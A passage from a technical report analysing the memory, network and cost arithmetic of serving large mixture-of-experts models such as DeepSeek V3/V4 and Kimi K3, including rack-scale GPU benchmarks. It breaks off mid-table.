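More GPUs provide that memory and also shorten each step. With eight GPUs, each one stores 32 experts for every layer, about 82 GB, which an H200 takes 17 milliseconds to read. If each GPU stores a single expert per layer, it reads only 2.6 GB, which takes an H800 under a millisecond. The batch can then grow to thousands of users without making each of them wait for the whole model. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) cites measurements by the search company Perplexity in which output per server rose as more servers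 joined the group. A dense model gains much less from a larger group, since a few dozen users are enough to spread out the time spent reading its weights.

### How DeepSeek spreads the model

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs because the two stages strain different parts of the hardware. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) reports that, for a model with V3's dimensions on 16 H20s, prefill does roughly a thousand operations for each byte it reads from memory, while decode with 64 users does about eleven. The H20, another NVIDIA chip for the Chinese market, can do far fewer operations per second than an H100 relative to its memory speed, but memory speed still limits its decode.

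The published design handles a request in these steps:

- A prefill unit of four servers (32 GPUs) reads the prompt. A few requests are enough to keep it busy, because a single 2,000-token prompt sends about 62 tokens to each expert. Every GPU can therefore hold nine routed experts per layer and still have plenty of work for each.
- The prefill unit passes the finished KV cache to a decode unit. For a 2,000-token prompt the cache is 140 MB, which takes about 3 milliseconds over a 50 GB/s network card.
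- In the decode unit, each conversation stays with one group of four GPUs, which hold its cache and compute its attention. The unit has 80 such groups, or 40 servers with 320 GPUs.
- At every layer the group exchanges data with the GPUs that hold the token's experts, and adds up their results before moving on to the next layer.

A layer cannot finish before its busiest GPU does, so GPUs holding popular experts would keep the others waiting. DeepSeek therefore duplicates those experts. According to *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026), 256 of the 320 decode GPUs hold one expert each, and the rest hold copies of the busiest. The system recalculates the placement about every ten minutes from recent traffic, because the popular experts change with what people ask about. The prefill unit also holds copies. Its 32 GPUs hold nine experts each, which makes 288 places for 256 experts.

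All this sending makes the network the limit on speed. Zhao and colleagues work it out for a system in which each GPU holds one expert and looks after 32 users. Each of the 32 tokens goes to nine experts, counting the shared one, as a list of about 7,000 numbers. The numbers travel out at one byte each and come back at two:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds per layer

DeepSeek keeps its GPUs busy during part of this delay by splitting the batch in two and computing one half while the other half's data is on the network. Each layer still takes two rounds, or 242 microseconds, so 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. This limits each user to 67 tokens per second, however fast the chips are. With the 900 GB/s links inside one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second, which Zhao and colleagues describe as purely theoretical.

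DeepSeek's production system of early 2025 was smaller than the 320-GPU design. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's description, lists 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decode. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) adds that each decode GPU holds two routed experts per layer and the shared one. Each GPU also does all the attention computation for its own users, so it needs a full copy of the attention weights. Based on the model's published dimensions, the weights take up roughly 24 GB per GPU, leaving more than 50 GB for caches. Together, the 144 decode GPUs have 11.5 TB of memory, about 17 times the size of the model.

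### A day in production

DeepSeek published its figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. They cover V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 with the same architecture.

| | |
|---|---|
| Servers in use (eight H800s each) | 226.75 on average, 278 at peak |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion (56.3%) came from stored caches |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
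| Input per prefill server | about 73,700 tokens/s, including the stored ones |
| Output per decode server | about 14,800 tokens/s |
| Speed for each user | 20–22 tokens/s on average |

Producing 168 billion tokens in a day at 14,800 per second per server takes 131 servers, and processing the input takes another 95, for a total that matches the reported average. About 58% of the servers were therefore generating output, although users sent more than three times as many tokens as they received.

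A decode server that writes 14,800 tokens per second, at 21 per second for each request, is serving about 700 requests at once, or 88 per GPU. If each request had 5,000 tokens of context, the caches would take 31 GB of the 50 GB free on each GPU. With a cache as large per token as Llama 3.1 405B's, they would take 227 GB. A full decode unit would serve about 12,700 requests at once, well above the 9,400 needed to keep each expert supplied. Users got about a third of the 67 tokens per second that the network would allow, so DeepSeek clearly chose throughput over speed.

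Cached input also kept costs down, because the system fetched its keys and values from disk and skipped the prefill for those tokens. This is practical because the cache for 5,000 tokens takes up only 350 MB.

DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and its theoretical revenue at $562,027, with every token priced at R1's rates. It reported a "cost profit margin" of 545%, which is profit as a percentage of cost. As a share of revenue, the more usual measure, profit would be about 85%. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes DeepSeek as saying its actual revenue was "substantially lower". Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the reasons: V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and users got a discount at night. The cost figure covers rent for inference servers but excludes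 research, training and staff. The Decoder adds that DeepSeek moved servers to research and training when demand fell at night, so the service did not have to pay for idle machines.

Outsiders have since reproduced the efficiency, though not the profit. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open version of the system running on 96 H100s. Each eight-GPU server processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, the output costs about $0.20 per million tokens. The test used uniform 2,000-token prompts and GPUs with faster links than DeepSeek's, so its throughput should be higher than a live service's. A single user who rented eight GPUs at the same rate and received 50 tokens per second would pay $89 per million.

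Newer GPUs can run the model in smaller groups. *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, a post by the developers of the open serving program vLLM, reports R1 running at 4-bit on two GPUs. Each GPU generated 3,072 tokens per second with 2,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek averaged per decode GPU. A GB300 has over three times the memory of an H800 and more than twice the bandwidth, and 4-bit weights halve the amount of data to read. Two GPUs still need 21 milliseconds to read the whole model, so each user gets at most 48 tokens per second when all the experts are in use. A larger group can raise that limit while keeping the large batch.

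### One user and a cheap server

The same arithmetic makes V3 expensive to run for a small group of users and cheap to run for one. Zhao and colleagues report that KTransformers, an open inference program, can run the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server with one consumer GPU, costing about $10,000.

KTransformers keeps the experts in the server's ordinary memory and runs them on the CPU, while the GPU handles attention. Each token needs only eight experts per layer, which hold about 20 billion parameters across all layers. At 4-bit, the CPU reads 10 GB per token, so 20 tokens per second takes about 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. That is a small fraction of what an H100 offers and within reach of a server with many memory channels. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 33 times as much. Personal computers benefit too. Zhao and colleagues say those with AI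 chips reach nearly 20 tokens per second on the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2, while dense models of similar ability, with about 70 billion parameters, stay in single digits.

This setup works poorly for more than one user, because a second user nearly doubles the number of experts the processor has to fetch. By the formula above, serving eight users would require reading about seven times as much data as serving one. The server's total output would rise by only about a tenth, and each user would get fewer than three tokens per second. With 32 users, each would get about one token per second. Long prompts are also slow, because prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, which a main processor does slowly. If it sustained two trillion operations per second, the expert computations for a 10,000-token prompt would take more than three minutes.

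Disk is slower still. A drive that reads 10 GB/s could load the experts for one token per second at 4-bit precision, or somewhat more if the most frequently used experts stay in memory. That may be fast enough for an overnight job, but it is too slow for a conversation.

The cheap server doesn't save money either. Running nonstop at 20 tokens per second, it would generate 1.7 million tokens a day. DeepSeek charged $3.78 for that many at R1's price in early 2025, so recovering the server's price would take about seven years, not counting electricity. People who run V3 this way presumably do so for privacy or control.

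### V4, V4.1 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper, reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion with 13 billion active. Both accept a million tokens of context. V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but takes only about a fifth more memory, because DeepSeek trained the model's experts to work at 4-bit precision. V4-Pro's weights fit on eight H200s but not on eight H100s.

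In V4, the cache changed more than the weights did. Some layers merge every four tokens into one cache entry, and for each new token the model uses only the entries that a fast search selects. Other layers merge every 128 tokens. All of them also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since those usually matter most. DeepSeek says that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as V3.2, a later version of V3, and 27% as much arithmetic per token.

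V4.1-Flash followed on 9 September 2026. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists 552 billion ordinary parameters plus 196 billion in lookup tables. With only a few layers building a compressed cache and the rest reading from it, the cache takes 890 bytes per token of conversation, 1/79 of what V3 needs.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Weights as released | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
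| V3 and V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | about 670 GB | about 70 GB |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 800 GB | about 7 GB |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | over 140 GB | 4–5 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in tables | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 511 GB | under 1 GB |

The developers of vLLM conclude that weights and batch size, rather than the cache, now limit capacity for V4.1-Flash. Singh described the opposite problem for Llama models, where the cache from a few long conversations could fill a server.

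V4.1's lookup tables also make better use of ordinary memory than KTransformers does. The tables hold information about short runs of words, and the model fetches only a few rows of 256 numbers for each token. These rows take up a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for the experts, so the tables can stay outside the GPU even on a server with many users. Four H200s can then hold the remaining weights, with about 38 GiB left on each for caches.

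A smaller model can also improve without new hardware. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that V4-Flash outperformed the much larger V4-Pro on independent tests after further fine-tuning. V4-Flash's architecture did not change, so it runs on the same GPUs as before.

The experts still have to exchange data, but V4 hides the delay better. The software splits the experts into small waves and begins computing each wave as soon as its tokens arrive, while the next wave's tokens are in transit. DeepSeek measured general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than with strong software that runs communication and computation as separate routines. It also calculated the link speed needed to hide the delay completely, which for V4-Pro is 1 GB/s for every 6.1 trillion operations per second the chip performs. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed would need about 320 GB/s. NVLink supplies that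 inside a server, but a 50 GB/s network card is fast enough only when the chip runs well below its peak, as it usually does in decode.

Independent tests support this. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that the largest gains for V4-Pro on GB300 racks came from spreading the experts over 16 GPUs instead of eight during decode and adding more prefill GPUs to feed them. They put the cost at $0.156 per million output tokens with each user getting 50 tokens per second. NVIDIA claims more than 150 tokens per second per user on the earlier GB200 rack. Sixteen GPUs are far fewer than 144, and the difference is mostly due to larger GPU memory and storing the experts in 4-bit precision.

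In the first weeks after release, software affected speed as much as hardware did. On release day, V4-Pro running on AMD's MI355X generated one or two tokens per second for each user. A month later, the same chips were producing over 100 times as much, after AMD's engineers replaced slow general-purpose routines with ones written for the model.

Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative to NVIDIA's, had V4 working on release day. DeepSeek tested its new expert scheme on both companies' chips, and Shan and colleagues say part of DeepSeek's official service has run on Huawei hardware since launch. They examined a recording of V4 running on 16 Ascend 950DT chips and judged the software well optimised. As of June, they had not published a like-for-like comparison with NVIDIA, so it remains unclear how much performance a Huawei chip delivers on V4. Some older Huawei machines are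 limited by memory. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.1* lists a minimum of two servers, each with eight 64 GB chips, to run that model at 8-bit, because one server has only 512 GB.

Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 differ. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors to train the model. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters attributes a narrower claim to Huawei, that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash. Running a finished model is easier for a new chip than training one, and there is now evidence from outside both companies that Huawei's chips can do it.

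## Kimi K3: a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that outgrows a standard server

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights for download on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight model. Eight H200s can hold DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but K3 does not fit even on eight of the newer B200s. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators.

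K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's models. In 92 of its 93 layers, a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters and a context window of one million tokens.

### What the weights take up

The model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 TB at 16-bit precision and 1.4 TB at 4-bit. Moonshot accounted for 4-bit storage in the later stages of training and released the model in that form. A copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face is 1.56 TB, about 11% more than the calculated 1.4 TB.

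The model's configuration explains the difference. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the parts that Moonshot left out of the 4-bit format, including the attention weights and the shared experts. The other experts have about 33 million parameters each, and there are 896 of them in each of 92 layers, for a total of 2.72 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, plus an 8-bit scale shared by every 32 parameters, these experts take 1.45 TB. The remaining 56 billion or so parameters take 0.11 TB at 16-bit, which brings the total to 1.56 TB.

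The extra 11% makes K3 too large for eight B200s. NVIDIA lists their total memory as 1.44 TB, which is 40 GB more than the simple sum but 120 GB less than the size of the actual files. Even at the nominal 192 GB per GPU, the total would be only 1.54 TB, which is still too small.

| Machine | Total memory | Left after the weights | Conversations of 128,000 tokens | Conversations of a million tokens |
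|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | does not fit | 0 | 0 |
| 8 B200s | 1.44 TB | does not fit | 0 | 0 |
| 8 B300s | 2.1 TB | 0.54 TB | 135 | 18 |
| 16 B200s | 2.88 TB | 1.32 TB | 332 | 44 |
| GB300 rack (72 GPUs) | 20 TB | 18.4 TB | about 4,600 | about 630 |

The last two columns are upper limits because they assume that the GPUs store each conversation's cache only once and reserve no memory for overhead. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that the model "can barely fit" on one of NVIDIA's eight-GPU B300 servers and needs at least 16 B200s.

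### How Kimi Delta Attention keeps long conversations small

A B300 server can hold 135 long conversations in half a terabyte because most of K3's layers do not keep a conventional KV cache. Only 24 of the 93 layers use the latent attention that DeepSeek introduced, and they store 576 numbers per token. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot first tried in a smaller model called Kimi Linear.

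Instead of keeping a key and a value for every earlier token, KDA summarises the whole conversation in one matrix per attention head, of 128 by 128 numbers, and updates that matrix with every token:

faded state = old state, with each row multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1

new state = faded state + β × key × (value − what the faded state returns for that key)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the new token is written. The fading lets the model discard old material at a rate it controls. The subtraction gives the method the "delta" in its name. If the matrix already holds a value under a similar key, the update writes only the difference, so the new value replaces the old one instead of adding to it. The model reads from the matrix by multiplying it by the new token's query.

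The matrix stays the same size however long the conversation gets. Each number takes four bytes, so a head's state is 65,536 bytes, and the state of a whole conversation is:

69 layers × 96 heads × 65,536 bytes = 434 MB

The 24 latent-attention layers add 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token. These results agree with LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which gives 54 MB of state on each of eight GPUs and about 27 KB per token. SGLang, like vLLM, is an open program for serving models.

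| Length of conversation | K3 | K3 if all 93 layers used latent attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.46 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.71 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.0 GB | 13.7 GB |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 29 GB | 112 GB |

A KDA layer's state takes as much memory as 5,461 tokens of latent attention, so KDA saves memory only in conversations longer than that. Most coding agents go well past that length because they accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens of files and tool output. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another 2026 model, needs about 7 GB for a million tokens, a quarter of what K3 needs.

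A fixed-size matrix cannot hold a million tokens word for word, so it loses detail as more text goes in. Moonshot therefore kept full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, which vLLM describes as preserving exact recall. The mixture does not seem to hurt reasoning over long documents. On a test of this kind by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 74.7, compared with 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. The inputs in that test run to roughly 100,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about recall at a million.

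Moonshot also claims that KDA makes decoding up to 6.3 times faster with a million tokens of context. Replacing 69 of 93 layers cuts the cache to about a quarter, so reading fewer bytes can explain only a speedup of less than four times over latent attention, even when the caches are much larger than the weights. Moonshot may have compared KDA with a more demanding kind of attention.

### Saving a state that keeps changing

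KDA makes it harder to reuse cached computation between requests. A coding agent sends the whole conversation again at each step, and the server avoids recomputing it by reusing the saved cache. With ordinary attention, the server can reuse the cache up to the point where the new request first differs, to within a small block of tokens. A KDA state has no separate entry for each token, so the server cannot roll it back to an earlier point. It can resume only from points where it saved a snapshot (vLLM, 2026).

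Saving a snapshot every 16 tokens of a million-token conversation would take 28 TB, more than the memory of a GB300 rack. Saving one every 32,768 tokens takes 14 GB, but the server may then have to recompute up to 32,767 tokens. vLLM therefore also saves a snapshot at the end of each prompt, where an agent's next request usually picks up. For a passage that many users share, such as a long system prompt, it saves a snapshot only when the passage appears a second time.

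A running conversation also needs working copies of its state. LMSYS reserves at least four state-sized slots, 1.7 GB in total, for each conversation. This lowers the B300 server's limit from 135 to about 100 conversations of 128,000 tokens.

Tensor parallelism usually divides a cache among the GPUs by attention head, but the remaining per-token cache uses latent attention, which stores a single compressed list for all heads, so each GPU has to keep a full copy. LMSYS found that eight GB300 GPUs had room for only 1.5 million tokens this way, or eleven conversations of 128,000 tokens each. It instead divided the cache by position, so that each GPU stores every eighth token, searches its own share and combines its result with the others' once per layer. This raised the capacity to 12.2 million tokens, or about 95 such conversations.

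LMSYS tested both versions by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents. With full copies on every GPU, throughput collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions. With the divided cache, it kept rising and reached 541 tokens per second at 48 sessions. The machine could hold all 48 conversations, but each ran at about 11 tokens per second, which users would have found slow.

### Speed, and why Moonshot asks for 64 accelerators

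When K3 serves one user, the GPUs read about 137 GB from memory for each token. The 16 chosen experts per layer account for only 26 GB of this, because Moonshot stored them at 4-bit. The rest is mostly attention weights and shared experts at 16-bit. Eight GB300 GPUs can together read 64 TB/s, so their memory would allow about 465 tokens per second.

vLLM measured 111 tokens per second on eight of these GPUs and 118 on sixteen. Doubling the hardware gained 6%, so memory bandwidth was clearly not the limit. Each token has to pass through 93 attention blocks and 92 expert blocks in turn, and at 111 tokens per second each block takes about 49 microseconds. Much of that goes on starting small calculations and combining the GPUs' results. LMSYS began at 44 tokens per second and reached 113, and its largest single group of improvements came from merging the exchanges between GPUs with the calculations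 around them.

Speculative decoding helps more than extra GPUs do. With a draft model that proposes seven tokens at a time, vLLM averaged 4.7 tokens per step on coding tasks, compared with 2.6 on creative writing, where the next word is harder to predict. Single-user speed rose to 331 tokens per second on eight GPUs and 370 on sixteen. The gain shrinks on a busy machine, because checking tokens that are then rejected takes time away from other users.

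A commercial service must serve many people at once, and K3 needs even more simultaneous users than DeepSeek-V3 because each token uses one expert in 56, compared with one in 32 for V3. By the formula used for V3, 32 users would use 44% of K3's experts and 256 users would use 99%. With 256 users, eight B300s must read the whole 1.56 TB at every step, which takes 25 milliseconds and limits each user to 40 tokens per second. With 64 GPUs, each GPU holds 14 experts per layer instead of 112 and reads them in under 3 milliseconds.

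Spreading the experts this widely only works if the links are fast. K3 limits the traffic by compressing each token's list of 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts. Applying the network calculation that Zhao and colleagues made for V3, with 32 users per GPU, gives:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 16 × 3,584 ÷ 50 GB/s = 110 microseconds per layer

With two rounds in each of 92 layers, the exchanges take 20 milliseconds per token over ordinary network cards, which limits each user to at most 49 tokens per second. They take about one millisecond over the links inside a 72-GPU rack. Moonshot AI recommends "supernode configurations", meaning 64 or more accelerators in one scale-up domain, saying that inference becomes more efficient as the group with fast links grows.

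The launch-day tests don't settle whether this advice is right. LMSYS tried spreading K3 by expert, but got its best results from groups of eight GPUs. Its highest total throughput, 2,633 tokens per second per GPU, came from 32 GPUs, with two groups processing prompts and two generating answers. But the software for K3 was only days old, and serving engineers have often found large gains in the weeks after a release, as they did with V4-Pro.

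At the other extreme, a single user could keep the experts in about 1.5 TB of ordinary server memory, as KTransformers does for V3. Reading 26 GB of experts per token at 200 GB/s would allow nearly eight tokens per second, compared with 20 for V3. The other 112 GB of weights would still have to go on GPUs, and consumer graphics cards hold far less.

### The release

Moonshot offered K3 through its own apps and API from 16 July, eleven days before anyone else could download it. Developers of serving software had asked for this gap so they could test their programs on the final model. During that time, Moonshot's own machines had to handle the early demand.

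On 19 July, Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions, saying that 48 hours of demand had brought it close to its capacity limits (The Korea Times, *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints*, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, and the company promised to reopen sales in batches. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. Moonshot split its subscription into one plan for general use and another for programming to spread the load more evenly, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*.

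Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expects that serving K3 to millions of monthly users would cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy. He blames the shortage on American export controls and on Chinese companies' difficulty making such chips at scale. Moonshot's published figures do not include the number of GPUs it had for serving K3, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the model's size and how much from the number of users.

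Moonshot AI charges $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they are already in its cache, and $15.00 per million output tokens. The discount makes coding agents much cheaper to run. A request with 100,000 input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 2,000 output tokens costs about 9 cents, compared with 33 cents without the cache. Moonshot reports a cache hit rate above 90% for coding, which suggests that it solved the snapshot problem well enough for its own service. The output price is about seven times what DeepSeek charged for R1 in early 2025, but K3 has less than three times as many active parameters, so computing costs don't explain the whole difference.

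Once the weights were released, other companies could sell access too. LMSYS names seven hosts that serve K3 with SGLang, including Google Cloud, Nebius and DeepInfra. NVIDIA offers a trial service. The hosts work under Moonshot's own licence. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* calls it a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but the model card calls it the "Kimi K3 License". *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes and Oratis, describes the licence's terms as more restrictive than those of the accompanying software.

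### Open-weight models from 2023 to 2026

Alibaba announced a rival model, Qwen3.8, on the same day that Moonshot paused its sales. The Korea Times reports that Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and that Alibaba promised to release its weights. The table compares Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 with earlier open-weight flagships. It omits closed models because their developers rarely publish their sizes.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for the weights as released |
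|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 140 GB at 16-bit |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB at 16-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | about 670 GB at 8-bit |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | about 1 TB at 8-bit |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 800 GB, mostly 4-bit |
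| Qwen3.8 | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | not given | about 1.2 TB if at 4-bit |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB, mostly 4-bit |

The figures for Kimi K2 come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). From Llama 2 70B to Kimi K3, total parameters grew 40-fold in three years, or about 3.4-fold a year. The growth is about 16-fold if counted from Falcon 180B, a larger open model from September 2023.

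Active parameters rose by only half between Llama 2 70B and K3. For most of that period they fell or stayed flat because developers switched to mixtures of experts, but K3 has three times as many active parameters as its predecessor, K2.

Memory for the weights grew 11-fold, much less than the number of parameters, because developers moved from 16-bit to 4-bit storage. The memory of an eight-GPU server grew about threefold, from 0.64 TB with H100s to 2.1 TB with B300s. There may be little more to gain from lowering precision further. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's experiments favoured 4-bit, which suggests that below 4 bits the loss of quality would outweigh the memory saved. If so, the next open model with twice K3's parameters will need about twice its memory, or roughly 3 TB, more than any eight-GPU server in NVIDIA's current range can hold.

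## The 72-GPU rack, and whether it sets the size of frontier models

Moonshot recommends 64 linked accelerators for Kimi K3, which a single NVIDIA rack can supply but an eight-GPU server cannot. The GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, each join 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single scale-up domain. A GB200 rack contains 18 trays of four GPUs, and nine trays of switches in the middle connect every GPU to every other. Some writers believe the memory inside such a domain determines how large a model a company can afford to offer.

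### What the rack changes

The GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of HBM. The GB300 rack has 20 TB, 31 times as much as a server of eight H100s, mostly because it links nine times as many GPUs. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* advertises 30 TB of "fast shared memory" for the GB200 rack, but more than half of that is slower memory attached to the rack's CPUs.

Each GPU can send data to the others in its rack 18 times as fast as a B200 can send it to another server through a network card.

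Fast links matter most in wide expert parallelism, where an operator spreads a model's experts over many GPUs, as DeepSeek did with V3. DeepSeek-R1's routed experts take up about 327 GB at 4-bit precision. In a group of eight Blackwell GPUs, each GPU holds 41 GB of experts and needs 5 milliseconds to read them. In a group of 32, each holds 10 GB and needs 1.3 milliseconds. At 125 tokens per second, a user receives a token every 8 milliseconds, so without speculative decoding the group of eight would spend most of that time reading experts.

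But the GPUs then have to exchange more data, in about 120 rounds per pass for R1. Inside a rack, the software can avoid most of the delay by running these exchanges during computation, as DeepSeek's software does for V4. Over a 50 GB/s network card, the data arrives too slowly for this to work.

### NVIDIA's test and an independent one

NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* reports that R1 on a GB200 rack produced up to 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU with groups of 32 GPUs as with groups of eight. The article doesn't give the speed per user for this result, though an AI-generated summary attached to it gives 100 tokens per second. NVIDIA sells the rack, and the result compares two ways of using it rather than a rack with separate servers.

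SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, made the second comparison in May 2026 on InferenceX, its public benchmark. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* ran R1 at 4-bit precision on a GB200 rack and on B200 servers, which use the same generation of chip but link only eight GPUs at full speed. Prompts and answers were about 1,000 tokens each, and the throughput figures include both. The costs assume $2.21 per GPU-hour for the rack and $1.95 for the servers.

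| Tokens/s for each user | Rack, tokens/s per GPU | Servers, tokens/s per GPU | Ratio | Rack, cost per million tokens | Servers, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 | $0.066 | $0.078 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.23 | $0.091 | $0.178 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 | $0.149 | $0.576 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 | $0.319 | $0.929 |
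| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

The rack's advantage is large only in the middle of the speed range. At 20–22 tokens per second, the speed DeepSeek gave its own users in early 2025, the two machines cost about the same per token. The peak ratio of 4.39, at 125 tokens per second, appears to be an interpolation, because the published runs include none on the rack between 91 and 164. The B200 runs never used expert groups wider than eight GPUs, so they do not show how well a DeepSeek-style group spread over ordinary servers would have performed.

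NVIDIA's engineers wrote the configurations for both machines, so the set-up was not fully independent, although the measurements were. The test is still more useful for judging the rack than NVIDIA's claim of a tenfold gain on Kimi K2 Thinking. That gain is relative to H200 servers, so it includes the effect of a newer chip as well as that of the links.

### Throughput against interactivity

In the same measurements, operators had to trade total output for speed per user. With four requests at a time, the rack gave each user 286 tokens per second, but each GPU produced only 61 tokens per second and a million tokens cost $10.12. With 16,130 requests, each user got 18 tokens per second, each GPU produced 14,659, and a million tokens cost 4 cents. Making each user's answer 16 times faster cut the rack's output about 240-fold. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives another configuration in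 which going from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut output from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU.

The best arrangement of the rack changes along this curve. The fastest runs spread the experts over eight GPUs, the runs at 91 and 164 tokens per second over 32, and the slowest run over four. With thousands of slow requests, every expert gets plenty of tokens even in a small group, so adding GPUs to the group would mostly add traffic. No run put all 72 GPUs into one expert group.

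The rack offers almost no benefit to a single user. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode stage into one routine that keeps running on the GPU, whereas ordinary software launches thousands of small ones. On eight B200s, TileRT gave one user of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 494 tokens per second. The fastest conventional software reached 256, even though it used 4-bit weights and TileRT used 8-bit. Memory bandwidth would allow about 3,000 at 4-bit, so delays in starting and synchronising calculations limited the speed, as they did for Kimi K3. TileRT can serve only one request per server at a time.

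### Why memory might cap the size of a model

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov (2026) starts from the time a chip needs to read all of its HBM. This is a natural length for a decode step because the weights don't change and need to be read only once per token. *Token economics* (2026) compares the resulting schedule to a train timetable in which a batch of 2,000–3,000 tokens departs about every 20 milliseconds, and a request that has just missed one waits for the next.

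Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, then assumes that weights fill half the memory and conversations the other half. A model too big for one scale-up domain can continue in a second or third, as a pipeline. Each domain adds the time to read its weights, while the caches add only half a full read in total, because each domain reads the caches of only the users it is currently serving:

time for one pass = (number of domains + 1) × time to read all memory ÷ 2

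If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds for a user to get 80 tokens per second. A GB200 reads its memory in 24 milliseconds, which allows a pipeline of two racks with a 36-millisecond pass. A GB300 has more memory but the same bandwidth, so it takes 36 milliseconds and allows only one rack. If 4-bit weights fill half of a rack's memory, the rack holds as many parameters as it has bytes of memory. The largest model is therefore about 27 trillion parameters on GB200 racks and 20 trillion on the newer GB300. The same calculation gives 1.3 trillion on H100 servers.

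A cap on model size is a guide to actual sizes only if companies have a reason to build up to it. Nesov argues that they do, because most of the tokens a service handles are input, and the cost of reading input depends on active parameters. Extra experts improve the model without raising that cost, so a developer should keep adding them until memory runs short.

He compares the cap with the size that would make the best use of each year's training compute. Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter per token. From published experiments, Nesov infers that a model with eight times as many total as active parameters should see about 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives:

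active parameters = √(training compute ÷ 720)

He assigns 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to 2024 models, which gives about 530 billion active and 4.2 trillion total parameters. That is more than three times the size H100 servers could serve at his target speed.

| Year of model | Training compute, FLOPs | Best size for that compute | Largest size at 80 tokens/s | Serving hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
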